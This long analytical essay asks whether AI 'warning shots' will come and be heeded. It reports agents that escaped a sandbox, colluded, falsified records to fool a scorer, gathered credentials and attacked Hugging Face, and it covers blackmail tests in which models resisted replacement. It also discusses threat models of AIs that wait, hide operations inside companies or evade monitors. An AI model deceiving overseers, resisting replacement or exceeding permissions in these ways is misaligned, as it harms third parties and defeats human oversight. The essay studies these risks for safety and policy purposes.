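The next condition, which the essay calls backlash, is that people turn against further AI development. But the obvious lesson of an AI-assisted cyberattack may be to buy AI for defence, and seeing robots fight in place of soldiers may make the public want more robots. These cases seem to me the hardest for optimists, because people could take the event very seriously and still speed up AI development.

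A warning shot is also more likely to be heeded if it disrupts daily life. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the south-eastern United States, did not reach the pipeline's controls, but it led to panic buying and queues for petrol. More sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The break-in at Hugging Face was easy to attribute and surprised many people, but it did not disrupt daily life.

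*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes the surprise as a little odd, because AI-driven hacking and an escape from a test environment were already public. Anthropic had reported the escape deep inside a 244-page system card. The essay suggests that the summer's incidents may have drawn attention partly because the companies stressed their importance. It notes that OpenAI's incident was also more serious, so presentation can't be the whole explanation.

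The last condition is that somebody has a legitimate policy ready, with advocates in a position to promote it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* leaves this condition out of its grading because it depends little on the event. For the same reason, people can do more about this condition beforehand than about any of the others.

### Drafting the response beforehand

*You yes you need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* (2026) argues for preparing in advance, because officials in a real crisis have no time to think and use whatever they already have. After September 11, the US government turned existing reports on intelligence reform into law, and also went to war with Iraq, a familiar enemy. In 2008, Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, drew on years of academic work on financial panics. When the paper's author asked people in AI policy for their plan, the answers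 amounted to flying to Washington and talking to everyone they knew.

The memo recommends that every AI organisation write a list of specific tasks for each of the one to three crises it considers most likely, and update it twice a year. Writing the list should also show the organisation what to do before a crisis, such as getting to know the staff of the relevant congressional committees. The author reports that people found plans inspired by the memo very helpful in responding to the Hugging Face incident. A reader of the memo said preparation could change the outcome if hackers used a freely downloadable model to cause chaos, because the easy response would be to ban such models, and concern about misalignment could get lost.

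The author admits that people will probably guess the wrong crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes to avoid guessing by identifying which response capabilities would be useful across many possible futures. That seems the better method for a government, which has to cope with whatever happens. A small campaign group can't prepare for everything and may do better with a few detailed plans.

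*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that agreeing in advance which events should trigger action would also make it harder to explain them away later. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives another reason to start early. It recommends emergency plans for a loss of control, among other scenarios, because AI that rapidly improves AI would leave much less time to adapt.

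Governments can begin to act on AI risks before a disaster happens. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. This listing falls far short of restraining the AI industry, but it is a first step based on a forecast.

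### The charge of hoping for disaster

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has often heard people on the same side say that they "just have to hope for warning shots". Elmore finds this callous and thinks it distracts people whose job is to prevent disasters. Hoping for warning shots may also be futile. Elmore imagines an AI killing several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. Hospitals report the deaths one at a time and blame power cuts or faulty software. By the time investigators find the truth, much of the public has lost interest.

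People who favour preparation reply that planning for a disaster doesn't mean wanting one, any more than a hospital's emergency plan does. *Preparing for a warning shot* says that serious work on the subject should explicitly discourage anyone from manufacturing a warning. A reader of Elmore's essay suggested hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", which needn't involve deaths.

The reply answers the charge of callousness but leaves a problem with incentives. Someone with a policy ready for an incident has a reason to exaggerate the next ambiguous one, and the public may stop listening after a few false alarms. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what to do now. Both want work done before any disaster, but Elmore would put it into teaching the public what such an event would mean, while the planners put more of it into drafting policy.

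### Which predictions can be checked

One early version of the view has already proved wrong. *Will there be warning shots?* says that around 2010 people argued the world would take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Researchers have since seen both in laboratory tests, and there was little reaction. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that such behaviour is least alarming in a contrived test.

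Shah's forecasts have done better. Breaking into a company's servers is a crime when a person does it, so the break-in arguably belongs in the category to which Shah gave a 90% chance. The forecasts for the two larger categories are still unresolved.

Claims about how governments would respond to a catastrophe are much harder to test. One participant in a forum debate considered a case in which AI unmistakably causes at least a million deaths in or near the rich world. They gave a better than 75% chance that nearly all seriously dangerous AI work would then stop for at least a month, and a better than 50% chance that it would stop for at least a year. They offered to bet on this, but the bet could be settled only if such a catastrophe happened.

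*Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, a play-money prediction market by the researcher Leo Gao, asked whether a single event would make several major AI organisations, including at least two from a list of six, sharply change direction and put substantially more effort into alignment. The event did not have to be a catastrophe. The market's price, which reflects how likely traders think the outcome is, at one point put the chance at 18%. A public statement calling the event a warning shot and announcing new priorities could count as a change of direction. OpenAI's statement in August, together with its pause in some training, comes close to that description, but Gao's question also requires other companies to have changed course because of the same event.

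## The view that they will come too late or be explained away

People who expect no useful warning shot disagree about why. Some think a dangerous AI would give no warning because it would wait until it could win. Others expect many alarming events but think people will never agree that any of them was a warning. Still others think people might agree, become frightened and then do something useless or harmful. Writers often treat these claims as one, although each needs different evidence. If an AI tried to take over a country and failed, that would disprove the idea that dangerous AIs wait, but nobody would know yet whether governments would respond well.

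### Why a dangerous AI might wait

Kokotajlo thought few AIs would be strong enough to scare people yet weak enough to fail, and that such an AI would probably realise that it would fail and wait for a better chance. So even if developers spent years building AIs of roughly this ability, they might never see an attempt.

This assumes that the AI wants something only a takeover would bring, judges its own chances fairly well, and loses little by waiting. People who answered Kokotajlo's question described AIs that wouldn't meet one of these conditions. An AI might not understand that it runs on a particular machine, and so wreck the data centre it depends on. An AI that cared only about the next hour might do enormous damage without minding what happened to it afterwards. Kokotajlo gave that sort of example less than a 1% chance, because an AI able to hack nuclear weapons could probably also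 make copies of itself with longer-term aims. Another respondent thought it about 5% likely that an AI would have so little to gain from waiting that it would gamble on a 1% chance of success and get only part of the way.

Someone in a later discussion suggested that the first AIs to try would be the ones that most overestimated their chances, so early attempts would tend to fail. That seems right for AIs that judge their chances badly, but a cleverer AI could correct for this bias and wait longer.

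Kokotajlo's argument helps explain why the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not wait. They were trying to pass a test, and an agent whose run is about to end gains nothing by waiting. AIs with short-term aims can therefore misbehave openly while an AI with long-term aims holds back, so a series of visible incidents is only weak evidence that no AI is holding back. Experiments can test whether today's models already hide misconduct.

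### One fault in many copies

Hubinger argues, mainly from cost, that advanced AIs will be much alike. Training the first one will cost far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies instead of training a new AI for each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Rivals that insist on their own AI will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. The first AI will then help build its successors and may pass its faults on to them.

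If Hubinger is right, well-behaved and treacherous AIs are unlikely to exist side by side, so there may be no honest AI to expose a deceptive one. An AI facing replacement would also have less reason to act early, since its successor would probably have the same goals. But the same argument implies that if the first advanced AI is safe, the others probably will be too.

Shah accepted that AIs would share their basic design but expected developers to train them differently for different jobs, and thought this later training would affect how safe each one was. Hubinger replied that this training would mostly direct a general system at a particular task without changing its ultimate goal. Shah also asked why misaligned AIs would all have the same wrong goal. Even identical AIs could come into conflict if each wanted something for itself.

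Hubinger and Shah disagree partly about what "warning shot" means. Hubinger counts an event as a warning shot for deception only if a model in real use causes obvious harm. Shah would count a case in which a developer catches a deceptive model in training and never releases it.

The break-in partly supports Hubinger's argument, because agents running on a small number of related models found one another and cooperated easily. But some agents refused to join the attack, and the cooperation left a long trail of messages. Copies that have to talk before they act produce evidence, so the argument is most worrying for copies similar enough to act together without talking.

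### Why people might never agree

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern argues that people call an event a disaster rather than a warning shot if it does serious harm, and that a sceptic can call it an easily patched bug if it does none. People who say they will worry once they see a warning shot are therefore saying that they will be convinced by whatever convinces them.

Early attempts at manipulation will also look silly. Gwern compares them to a small child coldly threatening to kill someone. Adults find this funny because nearly all children grow into ordinary moral adults, but parents who feared their child might not would find it chilling. Nobody has comparable experience of how AIs develop, so there is no good reason to be amused by their attempts.

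Gwern's main example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and people turned the threats into a joke with songs and memes. Yet similar personas later appeared in other companies' models, including a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Gwern attributes this to the many Sydney conversations that stayed online after the patch and ended up in the text developers collect for training.

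Gwern draws on the study of industrial accidents, in which investigators of a plane crash or a factory explosion usually find a string of earlier faults that people had got used to because nothing bad followed. Even near misses in the Cold War can be taken as evidence either that the world came close to nuclear war or that it was never going to happen.

All this shows only that people can dismiss a warning. Three Mile Island is a fair counterexample to the claim that they will. Gwern defines a warning shot as an event that does no real harm, whereas Hubinger requires obvious harm. Their arguments still fit together. Perhaps people will dismiss the harmless events, and the first harmful one will be too big to survive.

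How people respond to a warning shot depends heavily on what they already believe. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore describes seeing a computer talk and knowing at once that AI beyond human level would arrive within a lifetime. Elmore attributes most of that reaction to years of earlier thinking, after which one event could be decisive. Elmore thinks several earlier warnings failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that a wider loss of shared facts and of trust in experts makes it easier to reframe an event that might once have united a country.

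The break-in has produced some of this disagreement, but not always about the danger. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, investors called the talk of a slowdown an attempt by leading companies to write rules that favor themselves. They also acknowledged that AI would probably bring power cuts, bioweapons and uncontrolled swarms of hacking agents. Gwern's argument doesn't cover people who accept the warning but still oppose a slowdown.

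### Whether anyone needs a fire alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* is also about agreement, in this case open agreement that AGI is near. It gives historical reasons to doubt that such agreement will come. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped achieve it. If the people closest to an invention can't see it coming, others are unlikely to.

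Yudkowsky writes that leading AI scientists had in effect said they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools, once their own work stopped feeling so hard, or once an AI impressed them in ways that still seemed magical. All of these signs would come very late. He also offers a test for telling real uncertainty from embarrassment, which is to imagine that everyone on Earth gave AGI the same odds as you do and agreed that those odds justified acting. If acting would feel much easier in that case, the odds weren't what was holding you back.

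Grace replies that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person sitting among calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some diners had apparently been reluctant to leave before they finished eating or paid. Grace thinks alarms help in more ordinary ways. They wake people up and make an unbearable noise, and in schools and offices someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

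People have also acted on other dangers without an alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and countries began banning the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, also began with a small group and grew despite opposition until scientists met to agree on precautions. Grace accepts that shame about seeming afraid slows this process, but doesn't think it stops it. People can also create alarms deliberately by writing cautious rules years before an emergency. Those who write the rules don't look frightened, and those who follow them later have an excuse to act.

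Grace seems to have been closer to the truth about how worry spreads. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) called this the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that within the next decade at over 10%. People at the leading companies can evidently now say such things without much embarrassment, and no single event made that possible.

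But Yudkowsky was right that agreement would lag. In the week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge its implications. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress that summer, a reporter asked whether Hugging Face had come up. The answer was "not really", according to notes relayed in Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. Grace admits that gradual concern doesn't look obviously up to the challenge. It could still arrive too late if AI develops much faster than the ozone hole did.

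### What people might do with a warning

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that a warning shot would probably make things worse if it did anything at all. He meant an event widely blamed on AI, about as sudden as the September 11 attacks and at least a tenth as deadly. He thought such an event might frighten people but wouldn't give them a good understanding of the problem. They would make hurried decisions based on what they already believed, and the resulting laws could be hard to undo.

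Bensinger gave several ways for this to go wrong:

- The strictest rules might come in the places that were already most careful, and so slow down cautious developers more than reckless ones.
- A government might ban private AI development and build the technology itself, perhaps less safely.
- AI researchers might resent the rules and turn against safety work in general.
- The event might convince people that AI is extremely powerful and that they should invest far more in it.

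Bensinger also gave rough estimates, warning that they were unstable, and put the chance of such an event ever happening at 12%. If one happened in 2023, with AGI due in 2050 and only a 1% chance of a good outcome, Bensinger thought it was 85% likely to have no major effect, 12% likely to make the situation a lot worse and 3% likely to make it a lot better.

These figures are less gloomy than they look. If the chance of a good outcome is only 1%, a shock that makes things worse can lower it by at most one percentage point. The shock would then help on average if "a lot better" meant raising the chance above 5%. Bensinger partly concedes this by allowing that people who are desperate enough may have to gamble. The case against shocks is much stronger for those who think the world is already doing fairly well.

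Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, treats COVID-19 as a practice run that governments failed. After a pandemic that killed millions, they still had not banned gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Only a handful of researchers wanted to do that work, often with public money, whereas enormous commercial interests favour AI. Soares reasons that governments that couldn't manage this easier case won't manage AI.

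Readers thought this was a lot to conclude from one example. They pointed to the Y2K bug repairs, the tracking of dangerous asteroids and the Nunn-Lugar programme, under which the United States helped secure the former Soviet Union's weapons. A reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain had found it fairly easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that controlling AGI is harder than anything governments have done, so their past successes are not enough. The disagreement is then mainly about how hard the problem is. Someone who thinks moderately good regulation would be enough can accept everything Soares says about COVID-19 and still be hopeful.

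Yudkowsky had already given a more general reason for pessimism, which he calls the law of continued failure. He argues that an organisation that makes many obvious mistakes at once won't suddenly become competent after a disaster, because a competent one would have avoided most of them. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, contrasts AI development with NASA's response to Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable causes and fix them, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what went wrong.

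The contrast is fair but slightly overstated. After the break-in, OpenAI found that part of the cause was its training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. That is far less specific than identifying the faulty wire, but it gives the company something to change.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to learn the wrong lesson, because an AI weak enough for humanity to survive its failure won't look like a superintelligence. If a terrorist got past a model's safeguards and made a bioweapon, companies might say the model had been too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would fix the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out a good response, though. Officials who already wanted to invade Iraq used September 11 to justify it, and politicians who were prepared might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence. Like the people drafting emergency plans, they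 want politicians to be prepared before a disaster happens.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was the last clear warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the break-in, thinks a major warning shot has already happened and that there may never be another as clear. Cotra reached this view after reading the agents' messages and reasoning. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that the investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but the investigators said the company had cut nothing important to their conclusions.

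Hundreds of agents were working on shared projects, whereas Cotra had expected to find a few that had separately escaped their sandboxes. Some volunteered to risk failing their own tasks so that others could learn something useful. The investigators found the falsified records only on their second-to-last day. They also could not rule out that the AI model helping them read the transcripts had misled them, according to Platformer.

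Cotra's forecasts go well beyond these findings:

| | What the investigators found | What Cotra expects |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Agents falsified small parts of their records to fool an automatic scorer | Later agents will probably pay more attention to people, and could hide from them too |
| Persistence | Agents carried on projects that others had begun before their own runs ended | Within about six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company |
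| Visibility | The agents attacked an outside company, which noticed | More damaging incidents may never become public in such a dramatic way |

The most quoted line in Cotra's August post is that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is Cotra's judgement of how far agents' behaviour had moved towards a takeover, not the probability of one. The starting point was the worst publicly documented cheating of six months earlier, in which single agents altered tests or looked up answers. Cotra compared the break-in with that cheating on how many agents took part, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how deceptive they were.

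On August 30 Cotra clarified that the six months mentioned in the post apply only to the first step, when agents become able to set up a hidden operation inside a company. Some readers had taken the post to mean that a takeover could come within six months. After the first step, agents would have to weaken the systems meant to catch them and draw in newer models, while the company handed over more of its work. Governments and armed forces would also have to come to depend on those models. Cotra calls the whole sequence plausible but gives no date for its end.

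"Halfway" is an unreliable measure because nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. Moving from lone cheating to group cheating may have been easy once the agents found a way to talk, but keeping a secret from a company's staff for months may be much harder. Cotra's six-month forecast is easier to check because it runs out at the end of February 2027, although outsiders might not know if the agents succeeded.

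The prediction that no clearer warning will come has better support. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra explained that these agents were in an unusual middle ground, able to do very sophisticated things but apparently uninterested in hiding them from humans. Attacking Hugging Face wasn't very important to what they were trying to do, and if they hadn't done it, there might have been no outside victim and no investigation. Future agents might also tamper with records more successfully, or reason in a form that people can't read, so that investigators would have to ask another AI what had happened.

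This claim is milder than Kokotajlo's. It requires only agents that treat human attention as another obstacle, as these agents treated the scorer, rather than an AI that is planning a takeover and waiting for its moment. The German wiki episode, which OpenAI confirmed only after a press report, fits the worry about visibility. But Cotra's prediction also assumes that agents will improve at hiding their behavior faster than people improve at detecting it. METR is testing ways for outsiders to examine companies' training and monitoring from the inside. Cotra hopes these will help for now but expects many of them to fail once AIs become superintelligent.

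## The view that these are ordinary failures, made to sound larger

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, completely disagrees with Cotra. The institute is a research group critical of the large technology companies, and Khlaaf once worked on safety at OpenAI. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), an interview from the week after OpenAI's August report, Khlaaf said METR's investigators had jumped to conclusions from the agents' messages and written reasoning without seeing the system logs. Khlaaf thinks the break-in happened because a company neglected basic engineering, and that talk of AI "going rogue" distracts people from this.

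### Agents that did what they were built to do

Khlaaf argues that OpenAI trained agents to attack computer systems, set them an impossible task, gave them the tools to break out of a poorly secured, unmonitored environment, and then acted surprised when they used those tools. When the news broke in July, Common Dreams quoted a post in which Khlaaf complained that words like "rogue" stop people from distinguishing autonomy from a faulty reward function, a scoring rule that pays a model for something its designers didn't want. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner compares the agents to OpenAI's 2016 game-playing agent, which steered a boat in circles around a lagoon for points instead of finishing the race.

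Khlaaf also has an ordinary explanation for the cooperation that surprised Cotra. AI companies train agents to work together and advertise the fact. If the training data included hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, that might explain why the agents talked like comrades. Khlaaf would want to see the data and the rewards before attributing any intent to the agents. Eryk Salvaggio, in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, adds that "1,200 agents" sounds like 1,200 separate minds, when about 95% of them were repeated runs of the same model. Unsurprisingly, copies of one model, stuck on similar problems, had similar ideas. This is a good reason not to picture a conspiracy, but it isn't very reassuring. Hubinger also observes that copies share their faults, and finds this alarming.

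ndurner relays a useful distinction between misaligned means and misaligned ends. The agents took forbidden routes to the goal OpenAI had given them, and didn't seem to want anything else. The researcher Herbie Bradley argued in July that they showed none of the behaviour that AI safety theory predicts for capable agents with almost any goal, such as protecting themselves, resisting correction and gathering resources.

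The August reports made this view harder to defend. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access because these might help the group. One agent hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Bradley's point about self-preservation has held up better. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents never copied themselves off OpenAI's computers, although it calls them rogue because no human knew about or approved what they did.

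KQED's reply to the claim that the agents were doing their job is that OpenAI told them to hack but didn't tell them to break into another company. Whether this makes them "rogue" depends on what the word means. They certainly acted without permission, but there is much less evidence that they had aims of their own.

John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist who studies how to control AI models, told the Associated Press in a story published by WTOP that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let a model attack a system also let it analyse threats and build defences. AI models helped Hugging Face detect and study the intrusion, which supports his second point. But his argument is about what models can do, and it doesn't explain why these models attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

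Khlaaf says cybersecurity experts were the people least alarmed by the incident, and several have blamed the company more than the technology. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security at Meta, describes a "grad student lab" security culture inside companies racing to release products. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on the warning signs that staff missed. These criticisms are fair, but they leave out part of the cause. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and a flaw in a sandbox only matters if the model inside tries to get out.

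### Whether danger sells

OpenAI was working towards a stock-market listing when it disclosed the breach. Thickstun told the Associated Press that OpenAI has talked about the dangers of its technology for as long as it has existed, and that investors take this as a sign of the technology's power. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Khlaaf calls this framing convenient for OpenAI because it makes the models look extremely powerful and lets their makers avoid responsibility. OpenAI also signed a public letter warning of more AI-driven cyberattacks, which Khlaaf regards as an attempt to sell a solution to a problem the company had created.

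AI companies might also benefit from regulation. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter, with mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing. One expert cited in *OpenAI asks for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incident* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought this could help the company stay ahead by hindering competitors, who may be less able to afford the safeguards.

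If companies disclosed incidents mainly as advertising, we would expect them to volunteer the news, emphasize their models' abilities over their own mistakes, and change little afterwards. OpenAI's July statement partly fits this description. In it, the company called the incident unprecedented, referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", and gave a flattering impression of how it had found out. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI wasn't choosing whether to make it public.

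The August report fits the theory badly. It admitted that staff had seen agents misbehaving in May and June, which could put off potential investors. OpenAI also quarantined the internal model, delayed training runs and put its largest planned run on hold. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the company on the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that its new safeguards caused. State and federal officials also scrutinized the company.

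The delays, security repairs and official scrutiny are weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than they look. OpenAI itself reported the delays, and it gave no figures. It would have had to repair its security whether or not it told anybody, so most of the burden came from the incident and only the scrutiny came from disclosure. Internal messages about how to word the July statement would be much better evidence of motive.

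Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own, so OpenAI couldn't have invented it, though it could have exaggerated what the break-in meant. That would be true even if the motive were proven. The more practical lesson from Khlaaf is that a company's alarming statement can hide an embarrassing admission.

### The blackmail tests

Sceptics have a stronger case against laboratory results. The most disputed example is a test that Anthropic described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It often threatened to reveal the affair, and made this threat in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new AI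 as more capable and as sharing the model's values.

The same page of the system card explained that Claude strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. Anthropic had therefore designed the scenario so that the only options were blackmail or accepting replacement. Fortune (2025) reported this, but the BBC's headline, *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*, left it out, although the article quoted Anthropic's description of such behaviour as "rare and difficult to elicit". A rate of 84% is compatible with "rare" only because Anthropic had built the scenario to produce the behaviour.

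Later that year, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported a larger study of 16 models from several companies. Each model managed email for a fictional firm and discovered that Kyle, an executive about to shut it down, was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, and the firm was moving away from that goal. In another version, the researchers gave the model no goal and said its replacement would have the same priorities. They ran each version 100 times per model.

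| Model | Blackmail rate, replacement and conflicting goal | Blackmail rate, replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, which is still high given the instruction. In a separate scenario, every model leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor at least some of the time.

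Critics objected first to the model's lack of options. The researchers had implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, a co-author of the study, saying he tried hundreds of prompts on Claude before finding ones that produced blackmail. Lynch was shocked when the same prompts then worked on other companies' models. This is the best answer to the charge that the prompts were tuned to produce blackmail, since nobody had adjusted them for those models.

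One critic rewrote Anthropic's blackmail scenario to resemble an ordinary switch from one supplier's model to another's. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in only one of 30 runs, though it tried to undermine the switch in about half of them. In one version, the critic then deleted a line asking the model to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the next ten runs showed no signs of self-preservation. Yet deleting the line from Anthropic's original scenario didn't stop the blackmail. The samples are small, but they suggest that innocent-looking wording can change the results enormously, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in an office.

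Anthropic had conceded much of this in the study. It wrote that forcing a choice between failure and harm was unrealistic, and that putting all the important facts side by side might have nudged the models into using them. One of the researchers later defended the study as an existence proof, because Anthropic had trained Claude not to blackmail people even in far-fetched situations and the training had failed.

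The study also found some evidence that the models were not merely playing along with a test. In 500 further runs, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. But Anthropic acknowledged that what a model writes about its beliefs may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

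A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gave an explanation close to the critics' own. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of a model acting as an agent. On this account, Claude treated the prompt in the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. This weakens Anthropic's earlier description of the blackmail as "deliberate strategic reasoning". It also fits the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), which compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language and argues that both fields were too quick to see human traits and relied too much on anecdotes. The criticism about anecdotes applies less to the blackmail study, which had a control condition and hundreds of runs.

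The explanation may not be reassuring, because a model playing the part of a blackmailer still sends the email. The fault was at least fixable. Training Claude on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in these tests to about zero. The more obvious remedy, showing the model thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, only reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like the test, almost stopped blackmailing but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

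Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no such behaviour in real use, but a case has since been reported. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected. The paper's other examples come from simulations in which the researchers deliberately searched for failures. They call these examples early warning signs and advise caution about the rates. That label seems right, because a staged test can show that a kind of failure is possible, but only a case like the maintainer's can show that it happens without researchers arranging it.

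### Ordinary causes and serious accidents

Even if Khlaaf is right about every cause of the break-in, the danger could still be large, and Khlaaf agrees. Khlaaf, who has audited nuclear plants, points out that a badly built reactor can run out of control, as at Chernobyl, without anyone concluding that it was superintelligent. The Chernobyl explosion happened during a safety test for which operators had disabled some of the reactor's protections, but that doesn't make it a minor event.

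Ordinary causes may make a repeat more likely, because a company doesn't need an exotic new kind of AI to leave a test unmonitored. People also get used to small faults that do no harm. Anthropic's three escapes during testing had some of the same causes, including missing safeguards. So "warning shot" can be a fair name for an event with ordinary causes, if people are clear about what it warns of. The break-in is strong evidence that companies can lose track of powerful agents, but weaker evidence that those agents want power for themselves.

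### Better engineering or slower development

The remaining dispute is mostly about the remedy. According to ndurner, Anthropic took "cautious optimism" from its own three cases, expecting tighter monitoring and controls, along with more work on alignment, to overcome this type of risk. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks OpenAI relied on a single judgement of the model's intent at the start of the test. Alabi would reassess the risk whenever a long-running agent gains a new ability, and decide again whether the agent should continue.

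Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), however, expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Nate Soares told the Associated Press that people should take the break-in as a warning "to not make them smarter", which would probably require global collaboration.

For the July break-in, the engineers have the better argument. If responders had stopped the run in June, they would probably have prevented it, and a monitor that OpenAI already used elsewhere might have prevented it too. Their argument is weaker for future models. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. If each new model can find flaws that the previous one couldn't, security has to improve at least as fast as the models do, and slowing development is one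 way to give security time to keep up.

Khlaaf's position doesn't fully fit either side. Khlaaf wants compulsory audits by independent inspectors whom the company can't choose and who have access to everything they need. Khlaaf also wants companies to stop building harmful abilities such as hacking. Thickstun's point is a problem for the second proposal, because banning the skills that attackers use would also take them away from defenders. Khlaaf recalls advocating nuclear-style regulation while at OpenAI, and telling people there that they should want it if they really believed their own predictions of catastrophe.

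## Do dangerous systems show themselves in time?

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to improve security or slow development. Someone could expect many alarming incidents and competent governments, and still expect disaster because they think AI will go from alarming to unstoppable faster than anyone can react.

Let W be the time between the first alarming act and the point of no return. Let D be the time it takes someone to detect the act, P the further time until the people who could respond learn of it, and R the time their response needs to take effect. The warning is usable only if

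W > D + P + R

In the OpenAI case, D and P together came to 70 days, from the agents' first message on May 12 to OpenAI's statement on July 21. Nothing suggests that a point of no return was near. If one had come three months (about 91 days) after that message, everyone outside the two companies would have had 21 days to respond, less than the 36 days OpenAI took to follow its first statement with a full report. If it had come after two years, outsiders would have had 660 days, and the delay would hardly have mattered. People can therefore agree on every fact about the break-in and still disagree about whether warnings like it are useful.

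The calculation also depends on when the count starts. If it starts on April 20, when an agent left a stray file, the delay was 92 days, and the three-month window would have closed the day before OpenAI spoke. But nobody would have found one stray file alarming at the time, and the first alarming act is often obvious only in hindsight.

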